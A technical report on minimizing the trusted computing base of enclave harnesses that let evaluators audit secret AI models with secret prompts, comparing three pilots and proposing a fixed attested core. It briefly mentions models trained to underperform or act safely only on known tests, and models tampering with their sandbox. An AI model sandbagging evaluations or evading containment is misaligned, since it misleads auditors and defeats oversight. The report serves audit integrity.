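# Minimizing the trusted computing base of enclave-based audit harnesses

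## What an enclave audit harness is and what has to be trusted

An enclave audit harness lets an outside evaluator test a company's unpublished AI model with unpublished test questions, without revealing either side's material to the other or to whoever operates the machine it runs on. The harness runs inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the operator cannot read. The developer, which owns the model, supplies its weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to compute its answers. The evaluator, who may be a regulator, a public institute or a private auditor, supplies the tests. The harness runs the tests on the model and releases a score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a working pilot on a small open model, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports one on a proprietary Google model.

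### The conflict of secrets

Much of the information relevant to an AI system's safety is confidential for good reasons, and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information. The model's weights are the most sensitive. Training a leading commercial model costs tens of millions of dollars (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*), and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers and governments also treat weight theft as a national-security risk.

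The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret. If a question appears in a model's training data, a right answer may show only that the model has seen it before. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Leakage can be accidental or deliberate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could train the model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Some test sets, such as those on cyberattacks, also contain dangerous information.

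Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let P_D be what the developer wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the developer. Likewise, let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_D what the developer needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both P_D ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_D are non-empty. P_D ∩ R_E is non-empty whenever a thorough test needs the model's internals. P_E ∩ R_D is non-empty because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds. It does not need the questions themselves, but reading the prompts is the easy way to check.

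Current practice in this conflict favours the developer. Evaluators mostly send their prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. Some developers promise certain customers that they retain nothing, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. Evaluators almost never receive a copy of the weights to run on their own machines. Trask and colleagues knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

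The rest of this report uses one example. A developer has a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so the weights fill 140 GB. An evaluator has 2,000 secret prompts and scores the model's answer to each as pass or fail. The evaluator wants the number of passes and good reason to believe it, and the developer wants to keep the weights from leaking.

### What an enclave protects

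A computer's operator can normally read its users' data, because the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can access the memory of every virtual machine. The operator can also run a different program from the one a user requested and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call these violations of privacy and veracity, respectively.

The processor protects an enclave's data from being read by encrypting whatever the enclave writes to main memory. It generates a fresh key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, so the hypervisor should be able to read only ciphertext, but researchers have found ways around this protection on particular chips. Software inside the enclave has to encrypt files on disk separately.

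Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single process and had little memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, which is called a confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that programmers therefore no longer have to write special software for the enclave. But this puts an entire operating system inside the boundary with the secrets. Large models also need graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own identity key and attestation. An H100 with 80 GB of memory cannot hold the example's 140 GB, so the protected area would have to span at least two of them.

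Even a perfect enclave leaves some things visible from outside, including the pattern of memory accesses and the timing and volume of network traffic. It also doesn't stop the software inside from sending the secrets out.

### Measurement and attestation

Encrypted memory does little for a developer who does not know which program will receive the weights. The developer can identify that program by its measurement, a short cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the enclave. Changing any bit of the software changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second piece of software with the same hash.

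The machine takes its measurements while it starts up. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of remote attestation, present the process as a cascade. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can go on to measure the application. No stage may be able to alter the record about itself. A usual way to ensure this is a register that software can extend but never overwrite. If *r* is the register's value, *m* the hash of the next stage and H the hash function, loading that stage replaces *r* by

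H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. The final value depends on every stage and on their order. A malicious bootloader can add entries after its own, but it cannot remove the entry that gives it away.

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* page, for example, lists six registers for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. One holds a hash of the whole enclave image, another a hash of the Linux kernel and start-up files, and another a hash of the application. Each value is a SHA-384 hash, 96 hexadecimal digits long. If the operator starts the enclave in debug mode, the values in the attestation are all zeros, so the enclave cannot be mistaken for a sealed one.

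An attestation is a signed statement that carries these values to an outsider. Schnabl and colleagues write it as

A = ({*d*, …}, PCR, σ)

where PCR stands for the measurement registers, *d* for data that the software in the enclave has asked to include, and σ for a signature over both. On AMD and Intel chips the signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates vouching for each chip's key. On Nitro the hypervisor produces the statement. It can hold a public key, a nonce (a random number that the party asking has just chosen) and other data, and according to AWS the accompanying certificate expires after three hours.

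In the example, an audit on the lines that Schnabl and colleagues lay out, with the checks that Trask and colleagues prescribe, would run like this:

1. The enclave starts, generates a key pair, and issues an attestation that includes the public key and the nonces.
2. The developer checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate, that the nonce is its own (otherwise someone could replay an old report), and that every measurement equals the value it expects. The evaluator makes the same checks for itself.
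3. The developer encrypts the 140 GB of weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them. The evaluator does the same with the 2,000 prompts and the scoring code.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests in a sandbox, which is a mechanism that limits what a piece of code can read, write and call, and computes one aggregate result.
5. The enclave issues a further attestation that binds the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes it in a public log.

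The attestation from step 1 has to include the public key. Otherwise, the developer might inspect a genuine enclave's report and then send the weights to some other machine.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

If every check succeeds, the developer knows which code is running but has no evidence that it is harmless or correct. As Gloria Z puts it, the assurance that a given program is running "does not say anything about whether the code is policy-adherent". Trask and colleagues point out that an enclave might contain a working remote-login service, through which an administrator changes the program after the attestation has gone out, or might run opaque code that copies the user's data to an outside address. Either enclave would produce a valid attestation, as would one whose scoring program has a bug that counts every refusal as a pass.

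Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. An attestation identifies the system but does not establish that it is trustworthy. For software, that requires a competent person to read, test, or prove something about every line of code that could do harm.

Review helps only if the code under review is the code that runs. Reviewers read source code, but a hash identifies a binary file. *Dstack* (2025) describes how the two can differ if a developer deploys something other than what it published or an attacker tampers with the build. The remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary and hence the same measurement. *They don't care about this* (2026), a survey of enclave software in use, found that such builds are still uncommon. The measurement may also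 be incomplete, since feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can all change what a program does without changing its hash. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which identified incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities.

AI audits are harder to run in an enclave than simpler computations because each side would have to approve code that the other does not want to show. Trask and colleagues start from the textbook case of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. The millionaires can agree on a short open program, check its measurement, and each send in a number. Both can read all the code, and only the numbers are secret. In an audit, some of the code is secret too, because the developer's program for running the model may contain trade secrets and the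 evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test is designed to detect.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the promised secrecy or correctness. The idea comes from military computing. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) required that protection not depend on anything outside the TCB, and that the TCB itself be "as simple as possible consistent with the functions it has to perform". It explained that confidence becomes harder to justify as the amount of code grows. It also adopted older requirements that the mechanism checking each access to data be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

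In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) describe a much larger body of software outside the TCB that "can misbehave without affecting security". They add that a fault in this software may cause the system to refuse something it should have allowed, but never to allow something it should have refused. For an audit, this means that outside software may stop the run, but it must not be able to leak a prompt or forge a score.

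The *trusted computing base (TCB)* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the current official definition as the totality of protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy. That is a little too narrow for an audit harness, because a component with no protective purpose, such as a library that splits text into tokens, can leak the prompts if it shares memory with them. It is safer to ask, for each component, whose secret escapes or which result becomes false if it misbehaves.

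What has to be trusted depends on which parties distrust each other. The developer fears that the evaluator's test code will copy weights into the results. The evaluator fears that the developer will read the prompts or submit a more docile model than the one it sells. A regulator or customer who was absent from the audit and sees only the published score has reason to fear both, since they might agree on a flattering test. The cloud operator and the chip maker have no secrets of their own in the audit, but the others must guard against them. The operator could try to read the memory or pass off an ordinary machine as an enclave. The roles may also overlap, as in the Google pilot, where one company owned both the model and the cloud.

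The chip maker is the hardest party to guard against, because anyone who holds its certification keys can in principle produce valid attestations for software that never ran. Trask and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude. They concede that the lowest layer of firmware is closed to inspection, but add that it is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to single out one victim. Repeating an audit on different makers' hardware helps only in part. Schnabl and colleagues observe that readers can then choose which attestation to believe, but the secrets are only as safe as the least secure machine.

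The table applies the question to a plain harness in which everything shares one confidential virtual machine, with no barriers inside it.

| Component | Developer's weights | Evaluator's prompts | The score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | Can leak | Can leak | Can be forged, along with the attestation |
| Operating system and container software | Can leak | Can leak | Can be altered |
| Model server (loads the weights and produces the answers) | Can leak if a crafted prompt exploits a bug | Can leak to the developer | False if another model answers |
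| Test and scoring code | Can leak through the results | Can leak through a bug | False if the scoring is wrong |
| Host's hypervisor, disks and network | Encrypted | Encrypted | Can be withheld but not altered |

Only the last row is outside the TCB, and on Nitro even the hypervisor is inside it, because it produces the attestation. Everything else needs repeated review. Any change to measured software changes the measurement, so an evaluator who builds new test code into the image for each audit gives the developer an unfamiliar hash each time. If the test code arrives separately, as in the steps above, the hash stays the same, but unreviewed code runs beside the weights.

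The proposal is to split the harness into a small core that rarely changes and other code that runs confined inside it. The core would receive the secrets, confine the other code and sign the results, and both sides would review it thoroughly. The confined code would include the tests and, if possible, the model server. It could change from one audit to the next without either side having to trust the other's code with its secrets.

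## What existing harnesses ask the parties to trust

Three working harnesses show how much software sits between the chip and the score. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran the earliest in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. A group at the University of Cambridge built the second, Attestable Audits, in 2025. Google used the third in 2026 to let two outside organizations test one of its Gemini models with secret prompts.

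All three have roughly the same layers. The processor's firmware is at the bottom. The guest kernel, which is the central part of the operating system inside the enclave, runs above it. There is usually also a container system, which starts an application together with the libraries it needs. The harness proper, which receives the secrets and runs the audit, sits on top with the model server and the scoring code. For each layer, the parties need to know who wrote it, whether its source is open, whether an outsider can rebuild it and get the same hash, and how much code it contains.

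### Attestable Audits on Amazon's enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues wrote their harness in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors, and connected it to llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary processors. Llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which lack this protection, so a sandbox has to prevent bugs in llama.cpp from exposing the harness's keys. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model and the benchmarks were both public, so testing the prototype put no secrets at risk.

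At the lowest layer, Amazon supplies the hardware, writes the hypervisor, signs the attestations and runs the cloud, so a developer or evaluator who distrusts the cloud operator gains little from this design. Schnabl and colleagues chose Nitro as a lowest common denominator and expect Intel's and AMD's enclaves to allow a smaller TCB. Above Amazon's layer, the enclave image and build scripts are public, so anyone can rebuild and inspect the environment.

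The audit procedure described earlier is the second of three protocols. The first prepares the model. An enclave receives the full model M and quantises it, storing each weight in fewer bits, to produce a smaller model M_q. It then attests to the hashes of both models and returns M_q, encrypted, to the developer. This lets an audit run in an enclave too small for M. The attestation shows that M_q came from M, but whether the two behave alike has to be tested experimentally.

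The third protocol serves a customer who later uses the model. A new enclave fetches the earlier attestations from the public log, hashes the model that the developer loads into it, and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. For a prompt *p* and an answer *x*, it returns *x* with the attestation

A = ATTEST({HASH(M), *p*, *x*, R})

where R is the audit result. The customer thus has evidence that the answer came from the model that earned the score. Neither of the other two harnesses has this step. It leaves one gap that Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a customer may be able to reconstruct part of a model by sending it well-chosen prompts.

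Nitro enclaves have no disk, and unpacking a file inside one can take several times the file's size in memory. The harness therefore loads the weights and test data after start-up, so the start-up measurements do not cover them. The harness hashes the weights itself and adds the hash to the attestation, so any claim about which model was tested depends on trusting the harness as well as the chip.

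The sandbox also protects less than its name may suggest. In the published pseudocode, the enclave creates one sandbox for the model and the audit code together:

*s* ← CREATESANDBOX(M_q, AC)
R ← *s*.EXECUTE(AD)

Here AC is the audit code and AD is the audit data. This arrangement shields the harness from both the model and the audit code, but does not isolate those two from each other. If the audit code can read the weights, the developer's only protection is that the output is a single aggregate result. The paper states what the sandbox must prevent, but not which mechanism enforces those restrictions.

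Even the few lines that handle keys and signatures need careful reading. In the audit listing, the final call to the attestation function includes the hashes of the model, code and data but omits the result, which the enclave publishes separately. This is probably a mistake, since the paper's prose describes an attestation that also covers the result. But a programmer who followed the listing exactly would build a harness whose score anyone could change after it left the enclave. The preparation listing has a similar mistake. It encrypts the quantised model with a value that has already crossed the network, instead of the secret key described in the prose.

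### What the prototype cost and how well the model scored

Schnabl and colleagues tested four set-ups with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects), XSum (document summarisation) and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The enclave and two ordinary machines without enclaves used weights quantised to 4 bits, while a graphics processor (GPU) used the original 16-bit weights.

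| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat answers rated toxic | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

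On the same four cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the price per token, mainly because Amazon requires a larger machine, part of which stays with the host. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for the four-core machine without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

If each of the 2,000 answers in the running example takes 50 tokens (word fragments), the total is 100,000 tokens. That would take about 15 hours at the enclave's speed, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU. These times are for a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. They also wrote that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, but McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) have since described a trial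 on eight GPUs in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, using GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters.

The quantised model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, 7.5 percentage points less than the unquantised model on the GPU. Quantisation may explain only part of this gap. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the three runs of the same 4-bit model differ by up to 4 points. The GPU run also used different serving software and a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once). In a separate comparison outside the enclave, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% on the questions it answered in a readable form, and an 8-bit version scored 57.5%. Their summary scores were almost equal, at 0.488 and 0.49.

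The scoring rules mattered nearly as much as the hardware. The scoring program could not read many of the model's answers because they did not follow the instruction to reply with a single letter. Leaving those answers out raises the enclave's score from 51.4% to 57.4%. An attestation is equally valid for either figure, so someone who sees only the published score also has to trust whoever chose the rule. The ToxicChat result depends on a second neural network that classifies answers as toxic or not. It flagged 10, 12 and 11 answers out of 500 for the 2-, 4- and 8-bit models, and these differences are too small to be meaningful.

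### The 2024 trial with public assets

One team played every role in the Cambridge prototype. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the earlier trial, which tested whether two real organisations could agree on what to run. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public language model, in place of its own models, and the UK institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. The enclave was a container on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with AMD's SEV-SNP protecting the main memory and an Nvidia H100 running the model.

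The harness was PySyft, OpenMined's open-source framework for computing on data that its owner does not want to hand over. Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write and test the evaluation code on the mocks, then submit it with rules on its permitted inputs and outputs. The real assets went to the enclave only after both organisations had read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval. The enclave then returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

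The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing and approving the code, which is a long time for a script that put five rows through GPT-2 but far too little to review everything the script depended on. PySyft let the researcher import any outside Python package, so a reviewer who approved a short script also accepted the libraries behind it. The parties also trusted the operating system and firmware, and used attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia to confirm the identity of both. Anyone can run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever runs it.

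Participants asked for something like a web browser's padlock icon, which stands for a chain of certificates that few users inspect. Such an icon would save the parties time on the call, but it would not shrink the TCB, because someone would still have to do the review for them.

In the trial, the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company with a secret model would not allow. Both assets were also public, so a failure would have harmed nobody. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the central goal of protecting real secrets on both sides.

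### The Gemini evaluations of 2026

Google and its partners set out to meet that goal, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the results on 27 August 2026. Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

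Trask and colleagues describe the software in the AVERI pilot, which ran on a confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud with a single H100. Intel's TDX protected the machine's main memory. The virtual machine ran Confidential Space, Google's operating-system image for running containers in enclaves. The enclave also held PySyft, Nvidia's attestation software, and Google's model server with its libraries for running Gemini. Google sent the weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection.

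The model server received requests through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, so prompts did not have to cross a network to reach the model. But a program that listens on such a socket can still open other connections unless the operating system or container blocks them. Keeping the prompts inside therefore depended on the rest of the stack, where Trask and colleagues admit three departures from their design.

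The first concerns Google's code for running the model. The design allows a company to hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that they call only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Meeting this condition would have required running Gemini entirely on operations from open-source libraries. The team judged this too large an engineering task and left Google's proprietary operations in place. As a result, neither the tool nor anyone outside Google could check all of the code that handled the prompts. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

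The second concerns the operating system. Google publishes the source of Confidential Space and the hashes that a genuine copy should have, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source without them gets a different file, whose hash does not match. This falls short of the paper's own standard, under which anyone can rebuild every layer above the firmware. An evaluator has good evidence about how Google builds the image, but cannot check, by rebuilding it, that a particular image came from the published source.

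The third concerns attestation. The design has each party check the chip's signature itself, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied partly on Google for a check meant to protect it from Google.

These exceptions matter more in combination because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the model server and the operating-system image, and helped to verify the attestation. Google could have used the part of the model server that nobody else could read to hide code that copied the prompts. To send them out, that code would still have needed a way past Google's operating-system image, whose source is public but which outsiders cannot rebuild. Nothing in the accounts of the pilot suggests that Google attempted this, but Isaac and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".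 The pilot made the prompts much harder for Google to see than an ordinary test over its public interface would have, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some degree.

Google had to trust less because its weights stayed on its own cloud, under its own operating system and model server. The main outside software was PySyft, whose source code Google could read, and the main outside input was the prompts.

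Accounts differ on what left the enclave. A diagram in the paper shows aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. According to the text, AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and outputs, and its staff judged the outputs. OpenMined adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Probably the diagram shows the general design, and in the pilot AVERI received the model's full answers. If so, the enclave held no scoring code to review, but it released far more information than a single number. Attestation also could not cover the score, because people worked it out outside the enclave. The paper gives neither a score nor the number of prompts, so it demonstrates a way of handling secrets but offers no finding about Gemini's safety.

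Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models. They write that if a model tampered with its harness or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But ordinary attestation measures software only as it loads, so later tampering would not change the hash. The sandbox has to contain the model, which makes it part of the TCB.

### Which layers dominate

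The table sets the three harnesses side by side.

| Layer | Attestable Audits (2025) | OpenMined trial (2024) | Gemini, AVERI pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and attestation | Amazon; proprietary | AMD and Nvidia; Microsoft and Nvidia verify | Intel and Nvidia; Google helps to verify |
| Guest kernel | Linux; open, rebuildable by design | Part of the Azure set-up; no rebuild reported | Google's image; open, not rebuildable |
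| Container system | No separate layer reported | Azure confidential container | Google's Confidential Space |
| Harness | Cambridge's Rust code; rebuildable by design | PySyft; open | PySyft; open |
| Model server | llama.cpp; open | Code for GPT-2; open to both sides | Google's; partly closed to inspection |
| Scoring | Audit code in the sandbox | Python script approved by both sides | AVERI staff, outside the enclave |
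| What came out | One aggregate result per audit | Result to the researcher | Full answers to AVERI, by the paper's text |

The guest operating system is the longest component whose size is known. *More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 25 million lines or more for a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD chips. The paper counts 46,000 lines for Intel's TDX module, the software that manages such machines, and gives no figure for AMD's firmware. The operating system is more than 500 times as long as the TDX module, though this overstates the difference somewhat, because much of Linux's source is drivers for hardware that an enclave never uses, and a careful builder leaves them out. But even a small fraction of 25 million lines is more than two parties can read before an audit. None of the three accounts gives a line count for its harness or model server.

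Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in a system that also combines SEV-SNP with Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

When the model is secret, the model server is a harder problem than Linux. An evaluator can share the work of reviewing Linux with everyone else who depends on it, but only the developer can review a proprietary model server, and the evaluator wants to hide the prompts from the developer. Encryption cannot hide them from the server, which needs the prompts in plaintext to answer them. In the Gemini pilot, the evaluator could neither read all of this layer nor have a tool check it.

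## Dividing the harness into a fixed core and replaceable test content

The core's measurement can stay the same across audits because everything specific to an audit, including the weights and the tests, reaches the core as encrypted data after it starts.

### The life cycle of an audit

With a divided harness, the running example would go as follows.

1. The machine loads the core into an enclave, and the hardware measures it. At this point the enclave contains no weights, prompts or test code.
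2. The core obtains an attestation that includes its public key and both parties' nonces.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation against the core they have reviewed. They also check that the core has loaded the release policy they agreed on, a short file that states what may leave the enclave (here, one whole number from 0 to 2,000).
4. The developer encrypts the 140 GB of weights and its model server for the core's key. The evaluator does the same with its test content, which consists of the 2,000 prompts and the scoring code.
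5. The core decrypts both packages and hashes them before it runs anything from either.
6. The core starts one sandbox for the model server and another for the test content. Neither sandbox can open a network connection or read the other's memory.
7. The test code hands each prompt to the core, which passes it to the model server and brings back the answer.
8. The test code submits its result to the output gate, the part of the core through which every result must pass. The gate releases the result only if it fits the policy.
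9. The core signs a record of the audit and erases the weights, prompts and answers.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on nearly this plan for organisations that want to compute on each other's data without revealing it. Its core consists of a control program, called the attestation agent, and a runtime for WebAssembly, a portable program format in which code can call only the functions its host provides. The parties first negotiate a manifest, a file that lists the participants, their programs and data, the permitted connections between programs, and who may collect each output. One party sends the manifest to the agent, which then refuses any other until the machine restarts. The agent signs the manifest with a private key, and the chip's attestation contains hashes of the matching public key and of the nonce. Each party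 can therefore check both the rules and the software before sending anything.

The prototype shows that the sequence works, but its core is not small. The parties have to trust the agent, which is a Python web service, and the entire standard installation of Ubuntu Linux it runs on. The prototype also does not encrypt connections or verify who is submitting a program. Its attestation uses only what the processor itself reports, so it would not properly cover the agent and the runtime on operating systems that record their later start-up stages in a virtual security chip.

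A batch of 5,000 runs of a small image classifier took 2.40 seconds on an ordinary virtual machine and 2.75 seconds with both WebAssembly and the enclave. This is encouraging, but a model with 70 billion parameters on several GPUs is a very different workload.

### What the core has to contain

A task belongs in the core if one side could not safely leave it to code that the other side controls.

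| Part of the core | Task | What could go wrong if it were outside |
|---|---|---|
| Key handling | Generates keys, requests the attestation, decrypts what arrives | Whoever controlled it could read both sides' secrets |
| Device check | Checks the GPU's attestation before sending it anything | Weights and prompts could go to a device that the operator can read |
| Hashing | Hashes the weights and test content on arrival | The record could describe a different model or test |
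| Confinement | Starts the sandboxes and enforces their limits | Test code could read the weights, or the model server the scoring code |
| Relay | Carries prompts and answers between the sandboxes | Another model could supply the answers |
| Output gate | Holds each result to the release policy | Results could carry out weights or prompts |
| Signing | Signs the record | Whoever held the key could sign a false score |
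| Erasure | Clears the memory after the audit | The next audit's code could read what remained |

The core can leave most of the erasure to the hardware. If the enclave stops after a single audit, the key that encrypts its memory is lost. The 2cVM design works this way and keeps all its files in memory. A core needs its own erasing code only if it stays running for a second audit, so a minimal design would stop after one.

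Confinement is probably the largest part, because a sandbox usually relies on an operating-system kernel beneath it. Later sections compare ways to shrink that layer.

Much else can move out of the core, including network and storage software, which handles only encrypted data. The code that formats prompts, splits them into tokens, retries failed requests and computes scores can run in sandboxes. The evaluator wrote the scoring code but still has to trust it, because a bug there can produce a wrong score.

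### The signed record

The core's final statement can be a tuple of six values,

R = (*m*, *h*_W, *h*_T, *h*_P, *r*, *n*)

where *m* is the core's measurement, *h*_W the hash of the weights, *h*_T the hash of the test content, *h*_P the hash of the release policy, *r* the result and *n* a nonce. The core signs R with its private key. To verify the record, a reader checks the chip's signature on *m* and the core's public key, then uses that key to check the signature on R.

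Each value prevents a different deception. Without *h*_W, for instance, the developer could claim that the score belonged to another model. Without *h*_P, a reader could not tell whether the enclave had also released the full answers. Without *n*, someone could present last year's record as new.

Now suppose that the evaluator replaces 50 of its 2,000 prompts and repeats the audit. If the model passes 1,640 tests the first time and 1,652 the second, the two records are

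R₁ = (*m*, *h*_W, *h*_T, *h*_P, 1640, *n*₁)
R₂ = (*m*, *h*_W, *h*_T′, *h*_P, 1652, *n*₂)

The measurement *m* is the same in both, so the developer has no new code to read and knows that the core it reviewed is still in control. Building the prompts into the enclave image would have changed *m*, and the developer could not have told from *m* alone whether the code that handles the weights had also changed.

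The new hash *h*_T′ does not show whether the evaluator replaced 50 prompts, replaced all 2,000, or rewrote the scoring code. To let readers compare scores over time, the evaluator could publish separate hashes for the scoring code and each prompt. Anyone could then see that 1,950 prompts were unchanged. The evaluator would have to hash each prompt together with a secret random value. Otherwise, a developer could confirm a guessed prompt by hashing it.

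WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses enclaves to run AI features such as message summaries, is a precedent for logging hashes of prompts. Cloudflare keeps a log of the system's enclave images and prompt hashes, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). But a hash has to cover the structure of the content as well as the content itself. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that the system hashed the files in a folder in order of their names but left out the names. Someone could therefore rename files to make the program use one for a different purpose, and the folder's hash would stay the same. The consultants recommended hashing an archive of the folder that preserves the names. They rated the flaw as low-severity, and Meta had not made the change by the final review.

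### Three ways to admit content that the other side has not read

When test content arrives at the fixed core, the developer has not read the evaluator's scoring code, and the evaluator may not want the developer to read it. The core can confine the code, run it only after the developer approves it, or require a machine-checkable proof that it meets a fixed specification.

2cVM relies on confinement. When a program arrives, the agent quarantines it and compares the outside functions it needs with the manifest. If the program needs anything the manifest does not allow, the agent discards the program. Otherwise, the runtime restricts it to the permitted functions. Nobody has to read the program, so its owner can change it freely between audits. But Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this controls only which channels exist. A program with permission to write a result could hide secret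 data in that result, and they leave output filters to future work. An audit harness that uses confinement would therefore also need a strict output gate to protect the weights.

Approval can catch problems that a sandbox cannot, such as an unfair scoring rule. Trask and colleagues rely on approval and use a tool called syft-restrict to check any hidden code. But every change needs fresh approval. They report that the human work of legal agreements and code review is now the main bottleneck, and computing cost is a lesser problem.

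Checking the rules once is not enough if the parties can later vote to change them. Thijsman and colleagues make this criticism of Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, which keep the governing specification outside the enclave and let participants amend it.

Birgersson, Artho and Balliu built an enclave system that accepts a program only after proving that it meets its specification (*Trust and Verify*, 2025). The measured part of the enclave contains a specification for each function and Dafny, an automatic program verifier. The program arrives later, as data. If Dafny can verify it, the enclave translates it into Python and stores it encrypted. Otherwise, the previous version stays in use. Users have to read only the specifications and the fixed part of the system, and upgrading the program doesn't change the attestation.

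The specification for a sorting function, for example, requires that the output be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. The team replaced one sorting method with another, and Dafny accepted both. When they changed one "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in a vote-counting function, so that exactly half of the votes would count as a majority, Dafny rejected the new version.

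Dafny verified 747 of 771 sample programs inside the enclave. The average check took nearly three minutes, compared with about two seconds outside, probably because Dafny needs more memory than the enclave had. An evaluator could accept that delay, since the check runs only when the code changes. Five small functions that had passed the check ran about 50% slower inside the enclave than outside. The slowdown comes from this type of enclave, Intel's SGX, since the same Python code ran in both places.

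The harder problem is writing a specification that rules out everything harmful. The sorting specification allows only one output for each input, so a program cannot hide information in the output. Another example in the paper counts taxis in a city zone for competing companies, and its specification requires only that the count be zero or more than 100. A program could satisfy it by returning 101 plus a number that encodes one taxi's position. Dafny also has no built-in way to track where secret information goes.

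In the running example, the evaluator could fully specify a score that counts exact matches with an answer key, but a score that counts harmful answers would be much harder to specify formally.

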